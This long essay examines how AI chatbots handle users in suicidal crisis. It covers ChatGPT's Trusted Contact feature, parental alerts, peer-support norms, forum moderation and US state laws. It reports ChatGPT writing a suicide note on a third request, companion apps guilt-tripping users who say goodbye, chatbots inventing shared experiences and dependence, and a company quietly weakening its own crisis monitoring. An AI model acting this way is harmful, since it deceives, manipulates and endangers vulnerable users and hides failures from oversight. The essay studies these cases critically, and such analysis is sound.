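On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults a form of handover that brings in a friend or relative instead of the emergency services. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

1. **Opting in.** The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
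2. **Automated flag.** Software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. **Notice to the user.** ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. It encourages them to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
4. **Human review.** A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. **A limited message.** If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets an email, text or app notification. It says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no part of the conversation.

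The notice in the third step matters because it keeps the user informed. OpenAI promises that no reviewer will see the conversation and no message will go out unless the user is given this notice. The notice also gives the user a chance to speak to the contact before the company does, which would be the best outcome.

Suppose the 24-year-old woman had named her sister as her contact. Her first message might be too indirect to trigger anything. If she wrote something more explicit at 2:30, she would see the notice immediately, and a text might reach her sister by 3:30. An hour is a long time in a crisis like the Swedish one, and her sister would probably be asleep. Affinity's staff had a second contact to try, but ChatGPT allows only one, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

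If the user's sister wakes up and sees the message, she learns that something is wrong but not what. The message says she is not responsible for keeping the user safe, and OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, begin with care and listen. OpenAI is probably right not to share the conversation, because few people would name a contact who might read everything they had typed, and the sister can ask the user what is wrong.

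### Who finds it and who signs up

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can help only those who have set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked at how users learn about it. ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to Chatterjee, her editor or several other users they asked. When a colleague, Megan Lim, then created a new account, the app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact.

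When Lim asked about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT did not recognise it and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself after Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. This was a test with one new account, but it shows that a person can join without hearing of the feature. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency.

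A harder problem, raised by the psychologist Jennifer Lockman, is that people seriously thinking about suicide tend to feel they are a burden. Naming a contact means asking someone to take on the kind of worry they want to spare others. If the interpersonal theory of suicide is right about burdensomeness, the feature will attract people who have somebody to turn to and miss many of those at greatest risk.

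Some people at risk do want another person involved, though. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs a non-profit whose peer support groups are for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They had already learned from their groups that talking to someone can help, and Whiteside thinks this makes them more likely to benefit.

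Both points favour asking early. A person who feels well might name a friend as casually as they would on a form at the doctor's, and the choice would still stand in a bad month. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and it has published nothing on whether the notifications help. Wilcox added that a user can open another account, and that they could feel worse if their contact doesn't accept.

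### Alerts to parents

Companies have gone further with teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts for parents who had linked their ChatGPT account to their child's. Trained staff review possible signs of self-harm, then contact the parents by email, text and phone notification if they see acute distress. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent will be notified. Axios reported that Character.AI had introduced similar parental controls in March 2025.

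At first, Meta alerted parents who used Instagram's supervision tools if their child repeatedly searched for terms clearly linked to suicide or self-harm, as Ortutay reported in *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*. In July 2026 Meta extended the alerts to conversations with Meta AI, starting in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. A person checks every flagged chat before the alert goes out, and if the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta tells the parent. By late October the alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

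Not every company notifies anyone. The crisis measures described earlier for Anthropic's Claude.ai, from December 2025, and Google's Gemini, from February 2026, were referrals.

Parents usually set up alerts about their teenager before a crisis, so nobody has to enrol during one. But teenagers, unlike adult users, don't choose who receives the alert, and sometimes a parent is part of the problem. Meta AI encourages teenagers to talk to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counsellor, but it alerts only the supervising parent. Letting teenagers name a second adult would help those who cannot talk at home. No alert is sent about teenagers whose parents never turn on supervision, and these teenagers may have the least support.

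### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in early February 2025, aged 29. She had worked as a health policy analyst and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, as her mental health got worse. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with the chatbot, which her best friend found on her laptop months later.

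Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly for everyday things such as recipes and job applications. She had also given it instructions, copied from Reddit, to act as a therapist called Harry. When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including talking to a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted 988.

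By the standards of most tests, this was a fairly good referral. It did little for Rottenberg because she already had most of what it recommended. She had a therapist and lived with her parents, one of them a psychologist who studies depression, but none of them knew she was suicidal, and she needed help telling them. Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why she did not want to tell her therapist or anyone else, and helped her find a way to do it.

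Later, ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. A person who received that request would have known she was in danger, but nobody who knew her saw it.

*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. Reiley thinks that without it, more of what Sophie was feeling would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and that "she might be alive today". She also thinks the bullet points were easy to ignore, and that a therapist would have assessed the risk and questioned Sophie's harsh view of herself. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, and Reiley, a journalist, campaigns for regulation instead. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with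 help from mental health experts.

Reiley may be right that the chatbot took the place of a conversation with someone else. But she also believed her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling, and Rottenberg might have told nobody. We can't tell from one death which would have happened. The case does show that someone who confides only in a chatbot can go without the help they need, even when the chatbot recommends it and the people who could give it are in the next room.

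Trusted Contact did not exist then. It might have alerted her parents or her friend, but only if she had named one of them, and she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from all three. Wilcox would prefer companies to work with services such as 988, so that a trained counsellor could join the conversation and ask what was going on. This would pass the user directly to a counsellor, and it would suit people who "just want to chat". In the Koko trial, about three times as many people reported using a crisis text line as a suicide hotline.

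The difficulty is having enough counsellors. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If one in ten agreed to let a counsellor join, crisis services around the world would need to handle about 135,000 more conversations every week.

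## Peer support norms that do not carry over to a machine

Crisis services could not take on everyone who confides in a chatbot, so many people will keep talking to one, sometimes in place of a peer. Whether a chatbot can replace a peer depends on what peers are supposed to do. Forum rules mostly cover what members must not post, while the organisations that train and certify peer supporters have written more about why peer support works.

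*National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Awadalla, del Vecchio and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the US government thinks states should require of peer workers. The *National Practice Guidelines for Peer Supporters* list 12 values, drawn from surveys and focus groups with nearly 1,000 American peer supporters. *Intentional Peer Support* (Mead, 2014) teaches a method in which both people are meant to learn from the relationship. These documents are for trained supporters, many of them paid. Volunteers on Reddit won't follow all of the guidance, but it describes what people hope to find on a forum.

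### Shared experience

Awadalla and colleagues treat lived experience as essential to the peer worker's role and define it as first-hand knowledge, as opposed to knowledge gained "through representations constructed by other people". To be certified, a mental health peer worker should be able to describe their own difficulties and how they dealt with them. A language model learns from text that other people wrote, so anything it learns about despair is knowledge of the kind this definition excludes, no matter how much text it is trained on.

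Another person's experience is a kind of evidence for someone in crisis. The woman who wrote at 2:10 a.m. believes everyone would have an easier time without her. If a forum member tells her that he once believed the same about himself and no longer does, she knows of one real case in which the belief passed. Under the guidelines, supporters choose stories from their own recovery that fit what the other person is going through. SuicideWatch members do something similar without training. Shimgekar and colleagues found more self-disclosure and deeper empathy in replies to the highest-risk posts. The researchers also generated replies with GPT-4o. These followed the original posts more closely than members' replies did but were less varied, and the psychologists on the team thought they often lacked personal detail and emotional depth.

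A chatbot can easily imitate shared experience. Suppose the woman asks her companion whether it has ever felt like this, and it replies that it has. She may feel less alone for a while. But if she asks what helped, the chatbot has to invent a recovery, and she may rely on advice that nobody has tried. If she later realises the recovery was invented, she may also trust people less when they tell her they got through it.

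Some chatbots are designed to talk about themselves. In an experiment published in 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues had 47 people talk for three weeks to a chatbot that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its supposed life. People disclosed more in answer to sensitive questions when the chatbot had disclosed more. This could help in a crisis, when it matters that the user answers honestly about a suicide plan. However, the user would be confiding in response to a made-up story, and a peer supporter who made one up would be breaking the rule against misrepresenting oneself. It would be worth testing whether true statements, such as what the chatbot can't do and who might read the conversation, also make people more willing to talk.

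Passing on real survivors' stories is a much better option. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, Ursula Whiteside recommends that chatbots share accounts by people who have had suicidal thoughts and found ways through them. Whiteside has had such thoughts herself, and her non-profit publishes stories like these. Research on the Papageno effect gives some reason to expect them to help, though it mostly concerns the media, not chatbots.

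Attribution alone would not make this safe. A language model can merge several accounts or make one up, so it should retrieve stories from a fixed collection rather than write them from memory. The people in the stories need to have agreed to this use, and someone needs to check that each story describes coping and leaves out methods. Even then, the woman can't ask questions of the survivor, who doesn't know she exists. The story would work best as an introduction to a group where she could meet other survivors.

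If a user who feels like a burden asks whether the chatbot has felt the same, a good reply would be: "No, I'm a computer program, so I haven't. But people who felt like a burden have written about how they got through nights like this. Would you like to read what one of them wrote?" If she has just mentioned a suicide plan, the chatbot should ask about her safety first.

### Honesty about oneself

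The guidelines tell supporters not to make false promises or misrepresent themselves. Forums can't guarantee that supporters comply, because members are anonymous and some lie. A chatbot could follow the rule more reliably than forum members do, since its developers can train it to be truthful about what it is.

Whiteside thinks a chatbot should repeat "I'm a machine" every time a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but this may become another stock message, which users already dislike. The reminder probably matters most when the user asks, seems to believe the chatbot has feelings, or is about to rely on it for something it can't do. The reminder can then be part of the answer: "I can help you work out what to tell your sister, but I'm a program and can't check on you tomorrow."

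Companions can also mislead people with comforting promises that no company can guarantee, such as "I'll always be here." *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika. When the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship, users reported intense feelings of loss.

### The same words from a human or a machine

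If a chatbot is honest about being a machine, people may value its replies less. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that tested this with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a reply. AI generated every reply, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a "human" reply lower when they suspected, without being prompted, that its author had used AI.

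The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This suggests that chatbots should concentrate on practical help, which loses less of its value when it comes from a machine. But current models seem stronger on compassion, since they did much better on it than on practical steps in DistressBench.

Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply. But someone in a crisis may not be able to wait until morning. A reply that is worth less because it comes from a machine can still be worth having if the alternative is no reply.

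People do not always rate AI lower when they know what it is. In the four studies in *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* (691 participants), people preferred to receive empathy from a human but rated the AI's empathy higher. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) help explain such results in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which it was, and had them text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human was another participant, who was given the same instruction to be supportive as the AI.

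Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who had chosen AI and got it gave the highest ratings. People who had wanted a human but got AI rated the conversation about as highly as others rated their conversations with humans, though they were slightly more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had chosen AI, so the difference between the two groups who got AI seems to come from what they wanted rather than what the AI wrote.

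These findings are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues, who kept the words the same and changed whether they were labelled as coming from a human or a machine. Shi and colleagues compared a fluent model with an untrained stranger. Neither team tested support from a peer who had been through the same thing, and neither studied people in a suicidal crisis. Still, many people turn to chatbots in a crisis because they fear judgement, and for them, knowing that the replies come from a machine may be part of the appeal.

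### AI that helps peers write

If people prefer messages from a human, AI could still help peers who struggle to write them. Koko tried this. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that the app had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Helpers could send the AI's draft or edit it first. Recipients rated these messages more highly than those written by people alone, and response times halved. But Morris wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt "weird" and "empty". Koko withdrew the feature.

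Critics asked whether the recipients had given informed consent. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone had known about it, which makes it unclear who had found out what. He published no figures on the loss of value, so the episode is only anecdotal evidence, though it is consistent with the later experiments.

In the same period, Sharma and colleagues tested HAILEY, a more modest tool that suggested phrases to add or replace while a supporter was writing. In a randomised trial with 300 supporters from the peer support platform TalkLife, replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6% higher on an automated measure of empathy. The gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found it hard to write supportive replies. The trial took place outside the live platform, so nobody in distress received the replies.

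*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined how such a tool would affect the peers themselves. PeerPen adds two buttons to an imitation of Reddit. "Generate" drafts a reply to a post, and "Improve" suggests changes to a reply the user has written, which they can accept one at a time. The underlying model was trained partly on SuicideWatch conversations. Fifteen people with experience of mental health forums each used PeerPen to answer four or five real posts, then discussed it with the researchers.

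Eight of the 15 participants normally only read posts, and said they found supportive replies hard to write. Several felt more willing to answer after using PeerPen. Since many SuicideWatch posts get no comments, a tool that turned some readers into helpers could do a lot of good.

Participants felt a reply was theirs when they wrote first and the AI then suggested changes. When the AI wrote first, some felt like proofreaders. Two participants said they would normally draw on their own experiences, which PeerPen could not supply. One worried that easy replies would make helpers think less about the person they were answering. A forum moderator thought someone in crisis who discovered the AI's role might feel worse than if nobody had replied, because the helper had not bothered to write.

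Kim and colleagues also describe "authorship spillover", in which members who know that such a tool is available may start to doubt replies that people wrote without it. Only 15 people, 12 of them aged 19 to 24, made this prediction, and no one in distress read their replies. But Rubin and colleagues' finding about unprompted suspicion makes it plausible. A peer's reply is valuable partly because someone chose to spend time on it, and a forum could lose this even if every AI-assisted reply were excellent. An "improve" button that shows the helper a question, such as "Have you been through something like this?", would carry less of this risk than one that writes the answer. Forums should let members decide together whether to allow these tools and whether helpers must disclose them.

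### Mutual help

According to Mead, people who have spent years as patients can come to feel that they have nothing to offer, because every relationship consists of telling someone their problems and getting help. In peer support, both people give and receive. Mead's workbook quotes the psychologist Pat Deegan: "It is healing to learn that one needs and is needed". Being needed directly counters the feeling of being a burden, and one forum user in the Lancaster interviews described much the same thing.

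A chatbot can't meet this norm because it doesn't need the user's help, though it can pretend to. A companion might tell the woman that it was lonely before she wrote, or that it would miss her. If she believes it, she may feel needed for the first time in weeks, and this might help her for a night. However, Huang and colleagues cite research in which users who came to see a chatbot as having real emotional needs felt obligated to it, much as people do in unhealthy relationships. A woman who already feels that she fails everyone would then feel that she was failing the chatbot too.

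The chatbot would do better to help her notice where people need her. It might write, "You can't be a burden to me, because I'm a program. But you said your flatmate talked to you for hours after her break-up. What was that like?" The question lets her supply the evidence herself and doesn't imply that she has to stay alive for her flatmate's sake. Once she is safer, the chatbot could suggest a moderated forum where she might answer someone else's post. This would be a bad suggestion during a crisis, because some forum users come to feel responsible for other people's welfare.

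### Equal power

Under the guidelines, supporters do not exercise power over the people they support. This makes it easier to talk about suicide, especially for someone who has been hospitalized against their will. Intentional Peer Support's *IPS Approach* describes the relationship as a partnership rather than one in which one person needs to "help" another.

The company that runs a chatbot can read or keep the transcript, change the model overnight, close the account and, with some products, alert a parent or a friend. Users may still feel that they have more power than the chatbot, since they can give it orders, rename it or delete it. Forum moderators have powers similar to the company's, but members usually know that moderators exist and can argue with them.

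Awadalla and colleagues also want codes of ethics to cover conflicts of interest. A company that sells subscriptions gains if the woman comes back every night, unlike a forum volunteer. A chatbot can't remove these inequalities, and it would mislead her by calling itself her equal. It can explain them plainly when they matter: "I can't phone anyone. If this conversation is flagged, staff may read it and message the contact you chose." These details would have to be true of the particular product. A chatbot can also offer choices instead of instructions, such as asking whether she would rather wake her flatmate or text a crisis line.

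### Freedom to leave and freedom to stay

Peer support is voluntary on both sides. People receiving support can stop or ask for a different supporter. Supporters can decline to work with someone if their own history would get in the way, and should then refer the person to somebody else.

A chatbot can easily respect the user's freedom to leave, but some products don't. De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. A peer supporter who did this would break one of the most basic rules of the role. A chatbot should not beg the woman to stay for its own sake, but if she says goodbye during a crisis, it is reasonable to ask once whether she is safe tonight and who she could contact, because "goodbye" may itself be a crisis signal.

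Peer support matters partly because the supporter is free not to reply. If a forum member stays up until four in the morning to write to a user in crisis, she knows that the member could have gone to bed, and the choice to write suggests that she is worth the trouble. A chatbot replies to everybody, so she can't infer anything about her worth from its reply, however kind it is.

### Tiredness and absence

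Human supporters have limits. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Peer Supporters* warns that they may feel grief and distress when someone they support gets worse or dies, and recommends that programmes support them too. The NHS Leadership Academy's *Principles of practice* says supporters should know their limits, especially in a crisis, and ask for help.

These limits protect supporters, but they can also bring in other people to help. If the woman writes to the same forum friend every night for two weeks, the friend may get tired and worried and eventually say, "I can't do this by myself. Can we tell a moderator, or your sister?" A second person would then know. If the friend is asleep, the woman may post to the whole forum, and several people may answer. A chatbot never gets tired, so two weeks can become six months without anyone else finding out. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal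 thoughts that she was hiding from her therapist.

However, there are strong reasons for a chatbot to stay available. A peer's absence leads people to seek support elsewhere only if they have someone else to turn to, and a person whose friends are worn out may conclude that she really is a burden. A chatbot that pretended to be tired would be dishonest, and one that shut down after an hour might leave someone alone when they most need help.

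A chatbot should therefore do what a good supporter does when they reach a limit, without claiming to have reached one. It could write: "This is the fourth night you've told me this. We can keep talking, but I can't come round, and I wouldn't know if you stopped writing. Who could know about this by tomorrow? I can help you write the message." It should do the same if a user asks it to become their therapist. Whiteside suggests that the chatbot say it can't take on that role and then help the person think of somebody to talk to.

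### Do chatbots displace people?

The best evidence on whether chatbots draw people away from one another comes from a trial that OpenAI helped to run, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Shi and colleagues report whether participants would choose an AI, a human or both to talk about personal issues:

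| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preferences moved towards AI only when people could talk about themselves. The shift was significantly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, although nearly three quarters of the personal group would still have chosen a human. The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings, the more likely that person was to prefer AI afterwards. But the researchers did not randomise validation, so people who were already starting to like ChatGPT may have invited more of it. The survey also measured preferences, so it does not show whether anyone confided in their friends less.

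Fang and colleagues had published other results of the same trial in 2025. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social at the end of the trial. This held for all topics and for both text and voice. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The three-week trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared a companion with word games, gives less reason to worry. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. The companion group had a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but the difference had gone by day 21. If companions quickly satisfied people's need for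 company, the companion group should have had a weaker desire to connect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that the people who most wanted to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. An average effect of zero may therefore hide changes in the people most likely to become attached.

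Loneliness scores can hide dependence too. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more problematic use. A company that measured only loneliness would count these users as a success.

The five-minute experiments contain a more hopeful result, which Shi and colleagues do not emphasise. According to the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who talked to the AI and 62% of those who talked to a stranger had initially chosen AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of the first group and 45.5% of the second said they would choose AI next time. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people more willing to use it again, but talking to the AI barely changed the share who wanted AI, while five minutes with a stranger cut it by about 17 percentage points. The two questions differed, since one was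 about a past experience and the other about a future one, but the gap is large.

People also found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected. Fear of judgement is one of the main reasons people confide in a chatbot, and a short conversation with a kind person seems to reduce it. The strangers were told to be empathetic, and the analysis left out pairs in which either person wrote fewer than three messages, so a random forum may not have the same effect. Still, this is a good argument for chatbots that introduce people to a well-run peer group, and a company could test this by randomly offering some users an introduction.

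### Norms that a chatbot can follow

A chatbot can follow several norms because they concern what supporters do rather than who they are. The clearest is listening without judgement. In the studies by Shi and colleagues, people expected AI to be less judgemental than a human, and this expectation was one of the strongest predictors of choosing AI. Under the guidelines, supporters should also not assume they know exactly how someone feels, even if they have been through something similar. For a chatbot, this means asking "What is it like tonight?" instead of writing "I know how you feel".

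Mead's advice on repairing a conversation also transfers well. When two people stop understanding each other, one should say so, admit their part, apologise and ask what went wrong. If the woman replies to a list of helplines with "forget it", the chatbot could write, "I gave you a list when you were telling me something important. I'm sorry. What did I miss?"

Peer supporters do not diagnose, and they do not prescribe or recommend medication. A chatbot should follow the same rule, since it knows only what the user has typed. The guidelines also say that supporters do not assess people at all, but this conflicts less than it seems to with asking about suicidal thoughts and plans. The same guidelines encourage candid conversations about crisis and safety when the person wants them, and Awadalla and colleagues include crisis response and suicide prevention in the 40 to 60 hours of training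 they recommend. One worried person can ask another "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" without scoring the answer.

Peer supporters respect people's decisions and accept them as they are, but this norm becomes dangerous if a chatbot follows it too literally. A model trained to please its users could apply it to a decision to die. A human supporter is unlikely to make that mistake, because they would be frightened for the person and would usually say so. A chatbot has no such fear, so its developers have to build in the limit. It can accept everything a user feels about their life, but it must never agree that they should end it.

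## Who supervises the forum and who supervises the chatbot

On a moderated forum, other people can correct a dangerous reply, while the company that built a companion chatbot is almost solely responsible for correcting its dangerous replies.

### How forums moderate

Forums have to decide whether moderators check posts before or after other people can read them. Marshall, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums*, studied three of the seven British forums in the Lancaster project, which do this differently. They collected 504 survey responses and interviewed 42 users, and gave the forums birds' names to keep them anonymous:

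- **Dunnock** is a company's forum for people aged 10 to 25. Trained, paid moderators check everything before it appears.
- **Magpie** is part of a large health website. Members can post at any hour, but the trained volunteers who moderate it typically work during the day.
- **Sparrow** is for patients of a regional NHS service. Health professionals, paid moderators and trained volunteers share the work, also typically during the day.

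Dunnock's checks protect other members, but they could delay replies to the 24-year-old woman's 2:10 a.m. message. On Magpie, anyone awake could answer her immediately, but a cruel reply could stay up until morning.

Moderators also enforce rules on content. One Dunnock user approved of a rule that lets people with eating disorders talk about their day but not about how much they eat or weigh. Some forums add warnings or show only a post's title at first, so members can decide what they feel able to read.

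Because moderators miss things, forums also depend on members to report problems. In *Keeping Users Experiencing a Suicidal Crisis Safe Online*, Perry, Christensen and colleagues (2024) analysed 34 threads in which someone was acutely suicidal, along with 56 related private emails. The threads came from an organisation whose forums get nearly a million posts a year. Other members usually recognised the crisis before a moderator did. Some experienced members have the task of alerting moderators to people who need more than peer support.

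Once moderators stepped in, they dealt with the risk while other members kept offering sympathy and company. Perry and colleagues conclude that moderators do not need to do more, although the moderators in their earlier interviews had wanted to. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The team found the threads by searching moderators' emails for words associated with suicide, so it could not have found a crisis that moderators had missed. The threads also don't record what happened to people after they stopped posting.

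Moderators also need support, because they read a great deal of distressing material, often under a heavy workload. Marshall et al. recommend continuing training, colleagues to talk to during a shift, and supervision by senior staff. This should also help members, since an exhausted moderator is probably more likely to miss a post or answer it curtly.

### When moderation leaves people feeling silenced

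In the survey of the three forums, 56% of respondents felt safe posting about their own experiences and 14% did not. About 22% had felt distressed by posts they read. More than half of the responses came from Dunnock, and the researchers did not report the forums separately, so the survey can't show whether checking posts in advance makes people feel safer. The forums recruited the respondents, so the sample probably includes few people who had left because of a moderator.

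The interviews show more clearly how heavy moderation can harm users. One woman with an eating disorder wrote on Sparrow that she was terrified after eating. A moderator emailed her to say the post was not helpful to other users. She felt as if she was being told off at school, and said the email "made it far worse".

The effect can spread to members whose own posts haven't been moderated. One Dunnock user noticed how carefully other members chose their words, and felt that nobody was fully listening to the group. The same user described a better approach, "shutting it down in a friendly way", in which the moderator explains the rule, asks whether the person is all right and offers help.

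Marshall and colleagues therefore think that the same intervention can have opposite results. If it seems harsh or unnecessary, people feel undermined and withdraw, but if the moderator explains it kindly, they tend to accept it and stay. This fits the earlier interviews in which a moderator described editing posts as shaming. However, the team had too little evidence to develop its theory about self-harm posts, so applying the finding to suicidal members is partly guesswork.

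The finding probably also applies to chatbots. When a filter replaces a reply with a blank screen or a fixed notice, it rejects the user's disclosure without explanation. A better message would be "I can't help with that part. I'm not angry with you, and I'd like to know if you're safe."

### How little is known about moderators

Forums have decades of practice, but researchers have rarely studied what moderators do in a crisis. *Suicidal behaviours and moderator support in online health communities* (Perry, Pyle and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on trained moderators who support suicidal members. The search found 397 articles, but only five qualified. All five dated from 2007 to 2012, and each described a single forum.

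Training in these studies ranged from two days to six months. One Israeli service chose 15 trainees from as many as 160 applicants, and about half of those trainees finished the course. The moderators were volunteers in four of the studies, and in the fifth a doctor ran the forum alone.

The five studies listed moderators' tasks but gave little detail on how moderators did them. At ReachOut, for example, moderators read every post and answered any that had gone 24 hours without an adequate reply from other members. They had to report crisis posts, and any others they did not know how to answer, to a supervisor. None of the studies explained how moderators recognised a crisis, and none collected moderators' accounts of what the work was like.

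The review covered only peer-reviewed articles in English found in a March 2019 search, so it missed forums' own manuals and everything published later, including Perry's more recent work. Even so, a chatbot company that wanted to copy forum moderation would find many sensible procedures but very little evidence about which ones prevent deaths.

### One company in every role

On a support forum, members write most of the replies, moderators enforce the rules, and a charity, health service or company oversees the moderators. The developer of a companion chatbot does all of these jobs. It chooses and trains the model, writes its instructions, decides which replies count as harmful and runs the software that looks for them. On some apps, users write the characters, but the developer still decides which ones to host.

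The company also profits from frequent use, even when a subscriber has stopped talking to anyone else. The companion apps that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye show that a product can benefit the company while harming the user.

Forum hosts have interests of their own. A charity may need to show its funders that people use the forum, and the large platforms that host volunteer communities sell advertising. Dunnock, a company's forum, has the strictest checks of the three, so a commercial host can supervise carefully. If its moderators became careless, members would see the results and could complain to one another. A companion chatbot's user sees only their own conversation and can't tell whether a bad reply was a rare mistake or a common one.

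Commercial pressure can also make a product safer, since lawsuits and bad publicity are expensive. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18, which presumably lost it some business. But this was the company's own policy, and Character.AI is now for sale in bankruptcy. A new owner could reverse the policy wherever the law allows.

### Software that checks every message

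Companies could reply that their software checks every message, which no forum team can do. Constant checking is an advantage because Magpie and Sparrow normally have moderators only during the day, while software works just as well at 2:10 a.m. Software can also check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it, much as Dunnock's moderators check posts, but without a long wait.

Dunnock's moderators read everything posted. Other forums can do this too if they have enough staff for their size, but one with thousands of posts a day would need a very large team.

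A more serious problem is that software checks only for what its developers have specified. The classifier in the Ash study missed some crises, and the filters tested on counselling transcripts missed most of the bad replies. A forum member can see that an answer is wrong without a definition of harm. But the Swedish thread showed that other members aren't always a safeguard.

The company also judges its own monitoring. If it makes the software less sensitive, it will have fewer false alarms and miss more crises, and outsiders will see neither change. A flag does little good unless it leads to some action, and the Raines allege that this didn't happen in their son's case. Better software can reduce the number of missed messages, but only someone outside the company can check independently whether it works.

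### State laws in the United States

Congress has done little to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), so most American rules on companion chatbots come from the states. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*). California and New York acted first, in 2025, and each has since passed a stricter law to protect minors.

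The main texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and *S. 9051--B* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the fourth law, California's SB 1119.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Crisis protocol | Reporting and complaints | Minors |
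|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companies must keep and publish a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis service | Annual reports from July 2027 | If the company knows a user is a minor: notice that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service | No reports | The same rules as for adults |
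| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Companies must have safety plans and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm | Not covered in Lecher's account | Time limits and built-in mental health resources |
| New York S. 9051-B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Chatbots may not endorse, promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm | A public website for complaints | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features |

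### What the laws in force require

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It therefore seems to cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Of the two laws in force, California's covers what the chatbot writes as well as what the user discloses, while New York's crisis rule covers only how the company detects and responds to a user's disclosure. Grok's harmful reply to the simulated 13-year-old contained the referral that New York requires, although a court might still find that the reply was not a reasonable effort to address her suicidal thoughts.

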